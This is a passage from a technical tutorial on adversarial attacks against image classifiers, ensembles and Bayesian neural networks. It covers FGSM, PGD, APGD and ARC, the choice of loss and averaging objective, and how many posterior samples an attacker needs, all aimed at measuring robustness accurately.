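Many libraries' cross-entropy functions expect logits and apply the softmax themselves. Passing them p_bar applies the softmax a second time, which with ten classes reduces even a probability of 1 to 0.23. Feng and colleagues found this double softmax in the code of every earlier study they re-examined. They also advise keeping dropout on and normalisation layers fixed during the attack, so that the attacked members behave like those that make the prediction.

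### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM partly to test a theory. Other researchers had suggested that adversarial examples arise because networks are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear, and that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on them. Their results for undefended models were:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence when wrong |
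|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. An RBF unit responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern and is strongly non-linear. The RBF network made fewer mistakes, and its confidence in them was almost zero, as the theory suggests. The CIFAR-10 radius applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with the 8/255 used today.

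A further experiment showed that the direction of the change matters more than its size. A maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. Training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

These results show that the linear step is often enough to cause an error, not that the loss is linear throughout the cube. The step can still fall far short of the worst case. Feng and colleagues found Bayesian networks that kept more than 20% accuracy under FGSM but less than 1% under PGD. FGSM remains useful for adversarial training, where every update needs new perturbations and computing many gradients for each image would be slow.

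## How do repeated projected steps (PGD) improve on one step?

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and moves the full radius in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can adjust its direction. The difference can be large for averaged predictions. Feng and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained by variational inference, and its accuracy was 37.17% under FGSM and 5.25% under PGD with 40 steps.

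### The algorithm

The code below attacks an input x that the averaged prediction classifies correctly.

```
function pgd_on_average(x, y, members, eps, alpha, steps, restarts):
    best_x = x
    best_loss = loss of the averaged prediction at x

    repeat restarts times:
        x_adv = clip(x + uniform_noise(-eps, eps), 0, 1)

        for t = 0 to steps:
            p_bar = 0
            for each network f in members:
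                p_bar = p_bar + softmax(f(x_adv)) / M
            loss = -log(p_bar[y])

            if argmax(p_bar) != y: return x_adv
            if loss > best_loss: best_x, best_loss = x_adv, loss
            if t == steps: leave the inner loop

            g = gradient of loss with respect to x_adv
            x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
            x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
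            x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)

    return best_x
```

Each run starts at a random point in the ball. At every step, the attacker runs the current image through all M members, averages their probabilities and takes the gradient of a single loss on the average. This also recomputes how much each member contributes to the gradient. With a Bayesian neural network, the attacker can also sample new members at each step.

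The function returns as soon as the averaged prediction is wrong. If no point causes an error, it returns the point with the highest loss, which may not be the last one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) points out that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries runs every step even after the prediction is wrong.

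### Projection onto the cube

To project a point v onto the cube is to replace it with the nearest point z inside the cube. The squared distance between them is Σ_j (v_j − z_j)². Each term contains only one input value, and each value has its own limits, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately:

z_j = min(x_j + ε, max(x_j − ε, v_j))

The first of the two clipping lines at the end of the loop keeps each pixel within ε of its starting value. Suppose ε is 0.10 and a pixel that started at 0.50 is now at 0.58. A step of +0.04 would take it to 0.62, so the line clips it to 0.60. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can move back below 0.60.

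The cube stays centred on the original input throughout. The two clips can come in either order because both ranges contain x_j.

Clipping can shorten or cancel the change to an input value, but it never reverses it. A projected step therefore never lowers the loss under the linear approximation at the current point.

### Why "descent" climbs

Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, −L. The name includes "descent" because optimisation methods usually minimise something. Going down on −L is the same as going up on L, so the code has a plus sign in front of alpha.

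Tramèr and colleagues define the direction of each step as the vector of length at most 1 that has the largest inner product with the gradient. Under the l-infinity norm, that vector is the sign of the gradient, for the same reason as in FGSM. So a PGD step is an FGSM step from the current point with the smaller radius α. The linear approximation only has to hold over that shorter distance, although a step can still lower the loss if the curvature is strong enough.

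### An example of overshooting

Suppose an ensemble of three members assigns a single input value to one of two classes, and the attacker may change that value by an amount δ of up to ε = 0.6 in either direction. The members' probabilities for the true class are σ(2 − 10δ), σ(−4 + 10δ) and 0.9, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Raising δ fools the first member but corrects the second.

| δ | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Loss |
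|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| 0.15 | 0.622 | 0.076 | 0.900 | 0.533 | 0.630 |
| 0.30 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.900 | 0.479 | 0.735 |
| 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.511 |

At δ = 0 the first member dominates the gradient, and the loss rises as δ increases. FGSM steps to δ = 0.60, where the first two members have swapped probabilities. The average is again 0.600, so the loss is no higher than at the start.

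Starting at δ = 0 to keep the arithmetic simple, PGD with a step of 0.15 moves to δ = 0.15 and then to δ = 0.30. At 0.30, the average prediction is 0.479 and the ensemble's answer flips. The slopes of the first two members cancel there, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. The loss at this point is the highest in the allowed range.

A slightly longer step would have failed. With α = 0.2, PGD moves from 0 to 0.2 to 0.4, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 because the gradient has opposite signs at these points. The average is 0.506 at both, so the ensemble's prediction never changes. The ensemble is wrong only when δ is between about 0.21 and 0.39, and a step of 0.2 can jump over that interval.

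### Choosing the step size

Steps can also be too short. Ten steps of 0.01 change a value by at most 0.1, so at a radius of 0.3 they cannot reach the edge of the ball from its centre. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines a case in which PGD had been weaker than FGSM on tables of network-security data. PGD became stronger as the step size increased, and it overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 or more. The paper recommends α = ε/steps for such data. With that step size, PGD reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction, which leaves no room for corrections.

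A common step size for images is ε/4, or 2/255 when the radius ε is 8/255. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 gave the lowest robust accuracy most often.

No fixed step guarantees convergence, because the sign discards the size of the gradient. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, rewrite the move in one input value as

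α · sign(g_j) = (α / |g_j|) · g_j.

A sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which input value j has a step size of α/|g_j|, where g_j is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. Near a maximum inside the ball, |g_j| shrinks, so the effective step size grows when it should fall. One remedy is never to let the step size of any input value increase. After T steps, the loss at the average of the visited points is then provably within a gap of order 1/√T of the maximum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the sign with a scaling based on past gradients and proves a similar result. Both guarantees are for maximising concave functions, and a network's loss is generally not concave.

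The looping in the example above also happens on real images. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often falls into cycles on the boundary of the ball when it cannot fool the model. With fixed steps, no momentum and an unchanging model, PGD repeats the same moves forever once it returns to an earlier point. An attacker can therefore stop at the first repeat and get exactly the same robust accuracy. Stopping there cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models, but by less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models. The shortcut works for an ensemble with fixed members, but not if the attacker redraws the members at each step, because the gradient at a repeated point may then be different.

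### Steps and restarts

Most successful attacks need only a few steps. On the defended models that Doldo and colleagues tested, the median number of steps needed to make the model misclassify a vulnerable image was two or three. But a few images take far more steps, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Some models lose most of their apparent robustness only after many steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks under a small Euclidean limit in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each network still classified correctly after the attack. For one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, this share fell from 60.1% after 10 steps to 8.4% after 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2 percentage points.

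How far the 10-step attack went beyond a single step, relative to the change that the linear approximation predicted, was a better predictor of which models would collapse than the result after 10 steps. Its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811, and 0.819 in a check with an l-infinity limit, whereas the 10-step result had almost no correlation (−0.006). A wide gap between PGD and FGSM is therefore a reason to run PGD for longer.

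Restarts guard against a bad starting point. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima with similar losses even over 100,000 restarts per image, but they accept that isolated higher maxima may exist. Doldo and colleagues jumped to a new random point after each cycle, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven CIFAR models. Both results come from attacks on single models. Averaging models whose gradients point in different directions may create more separate maxima, so these results are weak grounds for skipping restarts.

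### Momentum and APGD

Momentum carries part of the earlier movement into the next step. One common version keeps a running sum m of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁

Dividing by the l1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the sum. If a gradient entry keeps changing sign, its contributions largely cancel, which damps oscillation.

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced, combines momentum with an automatic step size. Each step works as follows:

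1. Take an ordinary signed step from the current point and project it, which gives a provisional point.
2. Add 75% of the move to the provisional point and 25% of the previous move, then project again.
3. Record the new point if its loss is the highest so far.

The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole cube. The algorithm can halve it at checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if both the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, the search resumes from the best point found. In the one-dimensional example, halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 would break the cycle, because 0.3 is 0.1 away from either point.

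A simpler schedule fixes the decay in advance. With K steps in total, step k has size

α_k = ε(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which falls smoothly from 2ε to ε at the halfway point and to zero at the end. Yu and colleagues use this schedule with momentum.

The evidence for APGD over plain PGD is mixed. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of Croce and Hein's 43 models. Doldo and colleagues found plain PGD stronger on five of seven CIFAR models, in three cases by more than 10 percentage points. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran both attacks with cross-entropy on 29 models, and the results never differed by more than about 0.4 points. Gaps of 10 points are therefore unusual and may reflect details of the implementation or the particular models. Running both attacks is safer than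 assuming either one is stronger.

### Alternatives to cross-entropy

Even a search that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy loss can miss a perturbation that causes an error. Suppose one perturbation gives three classes averaged probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, with the true class first, and another gives 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The second has the higher loss, 0.97 against 0.92, but only the first causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a classifier that correctly classifies the input with the highest cross-entropy, although another allowed perturbation causes an error.

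Margin losses avoid this problem by comparing the true class with the strongest wrong class. For a single network, the margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that this loss is negative whenever the network is correct and zero or positive whenever it is wrong, if ties count as errors.

We can use log p̄ as the logits of the averaged prediction, which has none of its own, because applying the softmax to log p̄ returns p̄. In the table below, k is the most probable wrong class, and p̄_(1) and p̄_(3) are the largest and third-largest averaged probabilities.

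| Loss | Formula for an averaged prediction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p̄_y |
| Margin | log p̄_k − log p̄_y |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (log p̄_k − log p̄_y) / (log p̄_(1) − log p̄_(3)) |
| Probability margin | p̄_k − p̄_y |

DLR, also proposed by Croce and Hein, does not change when all logits are multiplied by the same positive number, so a model cannot score better just by having large logits. DLR needs at least three classes. With only two, the other three losses all rise whenever p̄_y falls, so their signed steps are identical in exact arithmetic.

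The choice of loss matters more for some models than for others. Across Croce and Hein's 43 models, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Xie and colleagues introduced the probability margin and found that it beat the best of these three losses by 0.03 to 1.56 points on each of their 29 models. Their full attack optimizes only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, and the margin for the rest. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, a much slower suite of attacks, on every model.

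Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step to limit rounding errors. One defended CIFAR-10 network scored 79.12% under ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% after rescaling. A plain margin loss gave 40.07%, so the simpler loss was enough for that network. On many models, 100 steps with the rescaled loss nearly matched a suite of attacks with at least 4,900 steps, but on one CIFAR-10 model the rescaled loss gave 47.05% and the suite gave 39.76%.

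These experiments cover models attacked as a whole, and not all of the remedies work for averaged predictions. Rescaling each member's logits changes its probabilities, and so changes the average being attacked. Rescaling log p̄ preserves the order of the classes, but if a member's gradient has already rounded to zero in its softmax, no loss computed from p̄ can recover it.

### Counting the cost

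Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through every member, so the number of pairs of passes per image is

steps × members × restarts.

A PGD attack with 40 steps, 10 members and 5 restarts needs 2,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, compared with 10 for FGSM. For 10,000 test images, PGD needs 20 million pairs. If each pair takes one millisecond, PGD runs for about five and a half hours and FGSM for 100 seconds. The final check after each PGD restart adds one forward pass per member.

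Stopping at the first error saves most of this computation on a weak model. Suppose 9,000 of the images are misclassified after an average of 4 steps in the first run, and the other 1,000 use the full budget. The total is then 360,000 plus 2 million pairs, about 12% of the original figure. Robust models take more computation to attack because most of their images are still classified correctly after every step. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, going from 10 to 200 steps increased the computation from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

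### What the result bounds

Every point that PGD visits lies in the allowed set, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over that set:

L(best point found) ≤ maximum loss in the ball.

The attack therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum loss. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM gives a bound of 0.511, PGD with steps of 0.2 gives 0.680, and PGD with steps of 0.15 gives 0.735. All three bounds are valid, but only the last exceeds log 2 (about 0.693), the loss above which a two-class prediction is wrong.

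The inequality is reversed for robust accuracy: the measured value is an upper bound, because a better search might fool some of the images that survive. Both ViT-B/16 results, 60.1% and 8.4%, are correct upper bounds on the same quantity, but the first is much looser.

Running several attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image counts as robust only if it is still classified correctly under every one. If one attack leaves 40 of 100 images correctly classified, another leaves 42, and only 35 are correct under both, then true robust accuracy on the 100 images is at most 35%.

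With posterior samples, the bound applies to the average used to score the altered image. Feng and colleagues used 10 samples at each step of the attack but 100 for the final prediction. The 100-sample average may still correctly classify an image that the 10-sample average misclassifies, so the attacker has to check the 100-sample prediction before counting the image as an error.

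## Should the attacker average predictions, logits, losses or gradients?

The attacker should combine the members' outputs the same way the classifier does. If the classifier averages probabilities, its answer depends only on the averaged probabilities, so the attacker should raise the loss computed on that average. Many published attacks average something else, which can make a weak classifier look robust.

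### Four objectives

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Classifier it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the averaged probabilities | −log[(1/M) Σ_i p_i(y)] | Averages the members' probabilities |
| Loss of the averaged logits | Cross-entropy of softmax[(1/M) Σ_i z_i] | Averages the members' logits |
| Average of the losses | (1/M) Σ_i [−log p_i(y)] | None of the classifiers in this table |
| Wrong votes | Number of members that do not choose y | Takes a majority vote |

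Averaging the members' loss gradients gives the same attack as averaging their losses, because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients.

Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This gives very confident members more influence than averaging probabilities does. Suppose three members assign the true one of two classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.0001. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.63, so the ensemble classifies the input correctly. If the logits are averaged instead, the true class gets a probability of only 0.25, because the third member outweighs the other two.

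Some defences average logits. In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several student networks from one teacher and average the students' logits. They argue that this preserves differences in confidence that averaging probabilities would smooth away. An attack on E-SMAD should therefore use the loss computed from the averaged logits.

### Jensen's inequality

The negative logarithm is a convex function, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function's values:

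−log[(1/M) Σ_i p_i(y)] ≤ (1/M) Σ_i [−log p_i(y)]

The average of the losses is therefore never below the loss of the average prediction. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the loss of the average prediction is 0.69 and the average of the losses is 1.20. The two are equal only if every member gives the true class the same probability.

Jensen's inequality alone does not show which attack is stronger. It compares two objectives at the same input, whereas the strength of an attack depends on which input each objective leads to. The average of the losses is an upper bound on the loss of the average, but raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity below it. The average of the losses therefore does not make the stronger attack just because it reaches higher values. The inequality alone also does not support the opposite view, held by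 Feng and colleagues, that averaging gradients is the weaker attack when the loss is convex.

By definition, the perturbation that maximises the loss of the averaged prediction gives the true class the lowest averaged probability available in the ball. Even a perfect search with another objective can at best match that probability. This argument for using the loss of the average doesn't rely on convexity.

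### Matching the decision rule

With K classes, an averaged probability below 1/K for the true class guarantees an error, and one above 1/2 guarantees a correct answer.

The average of the losses gives only half of this guarantee. If it is below log 2, the loss of the average is also below log 2, so the classifier is right. But with three or more members, no average loss, however high, guarantees an error, because one member's loss can grow without limit while the others stay confident and correct. Suppose nine of ten members give the true one of two classes a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it one in a million. The average loss is 1.39, but the averaged probability is 0.89, so the classifier is right. If all ten members gave the true class 0.4, the average loss would be only 0.92, but the classifier would be wrong.

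The same happens with the three networks from the FGSM example. Attacking the average of their losses gives the step (+0.3, −0.3), whereas the earlier attack on the loss of their averaged prediction gave (−0.3, −0.3).

| Step | Average of the losses | Averaged probability | Probability from averaged logits | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.600 | 0.614 | 2 of 3 |
| (+0.3, −0.3) | 1.105 | 0.626 | 0.660 | 2 of 3 |
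| (−0.3, −0.3) | 1.015 | 0.448 | 0.416 | 2 of 3 |

The step (+0.3, −0.3) raises the average loss from 0.877 to 1.105 but also raises the averaged probability from 0.600 to 0.626, so the attack fails. The other step reaches a lower average loss but changes the predicted class.

A better search would not help the attack on the average of the losses. The logits in this example are linear, so the average loss is a convex function of the input and reaches its maximum at a corner of the square. The attacker has already found that maximum, which is 1.105, so the attack fails because it maximizes the wrong objective.

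To see why the steps differ, write each gradient as a weighted sum of the members' logit slopes. With two classes, the objectives assign these weights, apart from a common factor:

| Member | Probability | Averaged probabilities: p(1 − p) | Average of the losses: 1 − p | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |

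Member 3 is already wrong, yet averaging the losses gives it 4.5 times the weight of member 2. The attack mostly makes member 3 more wrong, and this pushes the other two members towards the true class.

### When a different objective helps the search

FGSM and PGD don't always find the best perturbation, so they sometimes do better with an objective that doesn't match the averaged prediction. In the earlier example of a very confident network paired with an undecided one, FGSM steps the wrong way on both the averaged probability and the averaged loss. It succeeds on the averaged logits because the confident network's much steeper slope determines the direction of the step.

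*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) attacked an ensemble of four CIFAR-10 networks that averages probabilities. Because a saturated softmax in one member could hide that member's gradient, the paper also attacked margin losses computed from each member's logits. It compared three ways of combining these losses: taking their mean, taking their maximum, and picking one member at random at each step. The mean worked best, slightly ahead of the random choice and well ahead of the maximum. The paper did not compare averaging losses with attacking the averaged prediction using the same loss and number of steps, so it does not show that averaging losses is better.

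Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared averaging logits, probabilities and losses, and found that averaging logits worked best across several attacks and sets of models. However, their main goal was to fool networks outside the ensemble, rather than to change the ensemble's own averaged prediction. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) also averages logits for that goal.

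An attacker can safely search with several objectives, provided that the classifier's own rule decides whether each candidate has succeeded.

### Majority votes

A majority vote ignores how confident each member is. In the three-network example, no perturbation within the radius makes member 1 or member 2 wrong, so the majority vote withstands every attack in the square. An attack in the same square succeeds if the classifier instead averages the three networks' probabilities or logits.

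The number of votes, like the predicted class, has no useful gradient, so attackers usually replace each vote with the member's class probabilities. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* for randomized smoothing, in which one network classifies many noisy copies of an input and the most frequent answer is the prediction. They maximised the negative logarithm of the average probability and found that the resulting perturbations also made the actual vote wrong.

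Salman and colleagues warned against confusing this objective with the average of the negative logarithms. An attacker who maximizes that average is looking for an input that fools the underlying network despite the noise. Earlier attacks had used that average and been ineffective. Salman and colleagues limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation and averaged over noisy copies of the input instead of different networks, but the distinction between the two objectives is the same.

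They also tried an estimator that needs no gradient of the network and works even on hard votes. The attack was quite weak, and they suspected the estimates were too noisy. The method relies on Gaussian noise in the input, so it does not apply to a plain vote among a few fixed networks.

The average probability only approximates a majority vote. In an ensemble of three, two members that narrowly favour the same wrong class outvote one that is confidently correct, even when the average still favours the true class. Dividing each member's logits by a small constant before the softmax makes the average behave more like a vote, but it also shrinks the gradients of confident members.

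### Expectation over Transformation

Many papers justify their choice of average by citing Expectation over Transformation (EOT), but they use the name for two different objectives.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT to make perturbations that survive changes of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. For a target class t and a random transformation T, they maximised

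E_T[log P(t | T(x′))],

minus a penalty for visible changes. At each step they sampled transformations, such as rotations or renderings of a three-dimensional object, and computed gradients through them. The expectation is outside the logarithm, so this is an average of losses. In their best-known test they photographed a 3D-printed turtle from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in only 2.

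Keeping the losses separate makes sense for that task. The classifier labels one photograph at a time and nobody averages its predictions over viewpoints, so the attacker wants as many separate predictions as possible to be wrong.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied EOT to defences that transform their input at random. Its formula, E_T[f(T(x))], now averages predictions, since f gives the class probabilities. Later descriptions vary too. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes EOT as optimising the expected objective function, while Feng and colleagues cite it for the loss of the expected prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes averaging the gradients computed for each transformation.

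To attack the averaged prediction, the attacker can average the gradients of the members' probabilities, because this average is the gradient of the averaged probability. Taking the negative logarithm of the averaged probability only reverses and rescales that gradient. Averaging the gradients of the members' losses optimises the average of the losses instead.

Work on Bayesian neural networks contains both versions. Write p_w for the prediction of a network with weights w drawn from the posterior:

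| Work | Objective |
|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues | maximise E_w[L(p_w(x + δ), y)] |
| Feng and colleagues | maximise L(E_w[p_w(x + δ)], y) |

Carbone and colleagues predict by averaging the networks' outputs, but their FGSM attack sums the networks' loss gradients. Feng and colleagues' attack objective combines the networks in the same way as their prediction.

The two gradients are equal wherever all the networks give the true class the same probability, because the networks then have equal weights. This holds on the data in the theoretical limit that Carbone and colleagues study, where all the networks agree. The gradients can point in different directions once the attack reaches inputs where the networks disagree. Feng and colleagues list averaging loss gradients as one of several errors in earlier evaluations of Bayesian networks, so their corrected results don't show the effect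 of changing the objective alone.

### Drawing one member at random

A defender can also draw one member at random for each query and return its answer alone. If the defender draws member i with probability α_i, the expected accuracy on an input is

Σ_i α_i · [1 if member i is right, 0 if it is wrong].

The attacker knows these probabilities but not which member will make the prediction, so the right objective is now the expected error. Fooling even one member is a partial success. With two equally likely members, fooling one halves the accuracy.

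In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued for this kind of defence by modelling attacker and defender as players in a game. In their model, a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their method trains a second network on inputs perturbed to fool the first, then chooses between the two at random. On CIFAR-10 they reported 55% accuracy under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

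Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack they call adaptive PGD had overestimated the robustness of randomised ensembles. Adaptive PGD maximises the expected cross-entropy loss, which is the average of the losses weighted by α_i and differs from the expected error.

Suppose two equally likely networks have linear logits with slopes (3.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 3.5). Both logits equal 1 at the clean input, and a positive logit means the network predicts the true class. The attack radius is ε = 0.3.

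| Step | Logits | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.313 | 100% |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.644 | 100% |
| (−0.3, +0.3) | −0.2 and 2.2 | 0.452 | 50% |

The step (−0.3, −0.3) has the highest expected loss in the square, but it fools neither network. The step (−0.3, +0.3) fools the first network but not the second. Attacking the averaged probability would not help, because that probability is also lower at (−0.3, −0.3), where it is 0.525, than at (−0.3, +0.3), where it is 0.675. If the defender averaged the two networks instead of choosing between them, no perturbation in the square would change the predicted class.

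*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warns that attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective against a learner that chooses among its classifiers at random. It defines the optimal attack as the one that minimises the highest accuracy of any classifier in the set. Finding that attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear binary classifiers, if the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data.

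Dbouk and Shanbhag traced the failure of adaptive PGD to its gradient. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' slopes. Each step is therefore the same as a PGD step against a single auxiliary classifier with those combined slopes, and that classifier may not resemble any member. In the example, the auxiliary classifier starts with equal slopes in both input values, so the attack lowers both. If the weighted slopes cancel, the gradient vanishes and the search stops, even if each member is easy to fool separately.

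An attack is called consistent if it lowers the expected accuracy whenever every network classifies the original input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them. Adaptive PGD is provably not consistent.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers (ARC), targets the members one at a time:

1. Start with no perturbation and take the members in order, beginning with the one that the defender is most likely to draw.
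2. Approximate the member's logits as linear, and find its nearest decision boundary and the most efficient direction towards it.
3. Add a move in that direction to the current perturbation. If the boundary is within reach, make the move large enough to fool the member under the linear approximation.
4. Rescale the result to the allowed size, and keep it only if the expected accuracy does not rise.

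ARC needs only one pass through the ensemble when the members are linear. In the example above, its first move is (−0.3, +0.3), which fools the first network. For neural networks, ARC repeats the passes with smaller steps, recomputes the linear approximation each time and projects the result back into the ball. The proof that ARC is consistent covers only binary linear classifiers, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

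Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pairs of networks with Pinot and colleagues' method and compared them with single adversarially trained networks. These are the robust accuracies under l-infinity attacks:

| Images | ε | Single network, PGD | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
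| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under adaptive PGD, the random pair appears to beat the single network by about 11 to 15 points. ARC eliminates this advantage on all four datasets. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate. With five different architectures on CIFAR-10, the pair's robust accuracy was 14 to 20 points lower under ARC than under adaptive PGD, and always below the single network's.

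The single networks in the table were attacked only with PGD, which could have made them look more robust than they are. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of drawing the first network while attacking with ARC. Robust accuracy was highest when that probability was 1, that is, when only the first network was used.

Random restarts did not make adaptive PGD stronger. On the CIFAR-10 pair, accuracy under attack was 62.95% with ten restarts and 61.10% with the basic version. Restarts find perturbations with a higher expected loss, but these can fool fewer members, as in the two-network example.

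The gap was even larger for three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes the members vulnerable to different perturbations. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images carrying perturbations made against the others, but none of those carrying perturbations made against itself. With each network equally likely to be used for a prediction, accuracy at 8/255 was 43.36% under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

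## How many networks must the attacker sample?

An attacker can compute the exact gradient of a five-network ensemble by combining the gradients of all five networks. With a Bayesian neural network, the attacker can only estimate the gradient from M networks drawn from the posterior. If M is too small, noise in the estimate sends many attack steps in the wrong direction, and the classifier appears more robust than it is.

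### The chance of a wrong sign

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. For one input value, let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation, across the posterior, of the slopes of the networks' true-class probabilities. The average of M independent slopes also has mean μ, but its standard deviation is only σ/√M. Its distribution is roughly normal when M is large, so the chance that it has the wrong sign is about

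Φ(−√M |μ| / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The table assumes that |μ|/σ is 0.1 for every input value. In the linear approximation, a wrong sign lowers the loss by as much as the right sign would have raised it. If a fraction q of the signs is wrong, the step therefore achieves on average 1 − 2q times the gain that the exact gradient would give.

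| Networks sampled | Wrong signs | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 25% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99% |

The number of networks needed is proportional to the inverse square of |μ|/σ. Getting 95% of the signs right takes about 270 networks at a ratio of 0.1 and 11 at 0.5. In a real image the ratio varies from pixel to pixel. The pixels with the smallest mean slopes tend to get the most wrong signs, but they also affect the loss least.

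In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) compared the gradient signs from small samples of networks with those from 100 sampled networks on MNIST. With ten networks or fewer, typically less than about 70% of the signs agreed.

Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the attacker computes a perturbation on one set of sampled networks and the defender classifies the result with another. For linear classifiers, they prove that the attack fails exactly when the distance to the defender's decision boundary, measured along the perturbation, is greater than the perturbation's length. This distance is shorter when the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the boundary is smaller. Sampling more networks for the attack tends to reduce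 this angle.

One experiment varied the number of samples on CIFAR-100, using an adversarially trained network with a randomized last layer. As the number of samples increased from 1 to 5 to 10, the mean cosine of the angle rose from 0.203 to 0.255 to 0.268, and accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.0% to 43.9%.

### Bias from the logarithm

The attacker's loss is the negative logarithm of a sampled mean. By Jensen's inequality, it is on average higher than the loss of the full posterior average. If the networks' true-class probabilities have mean p and variance v, the excess is approximately

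v / (2Mp²).

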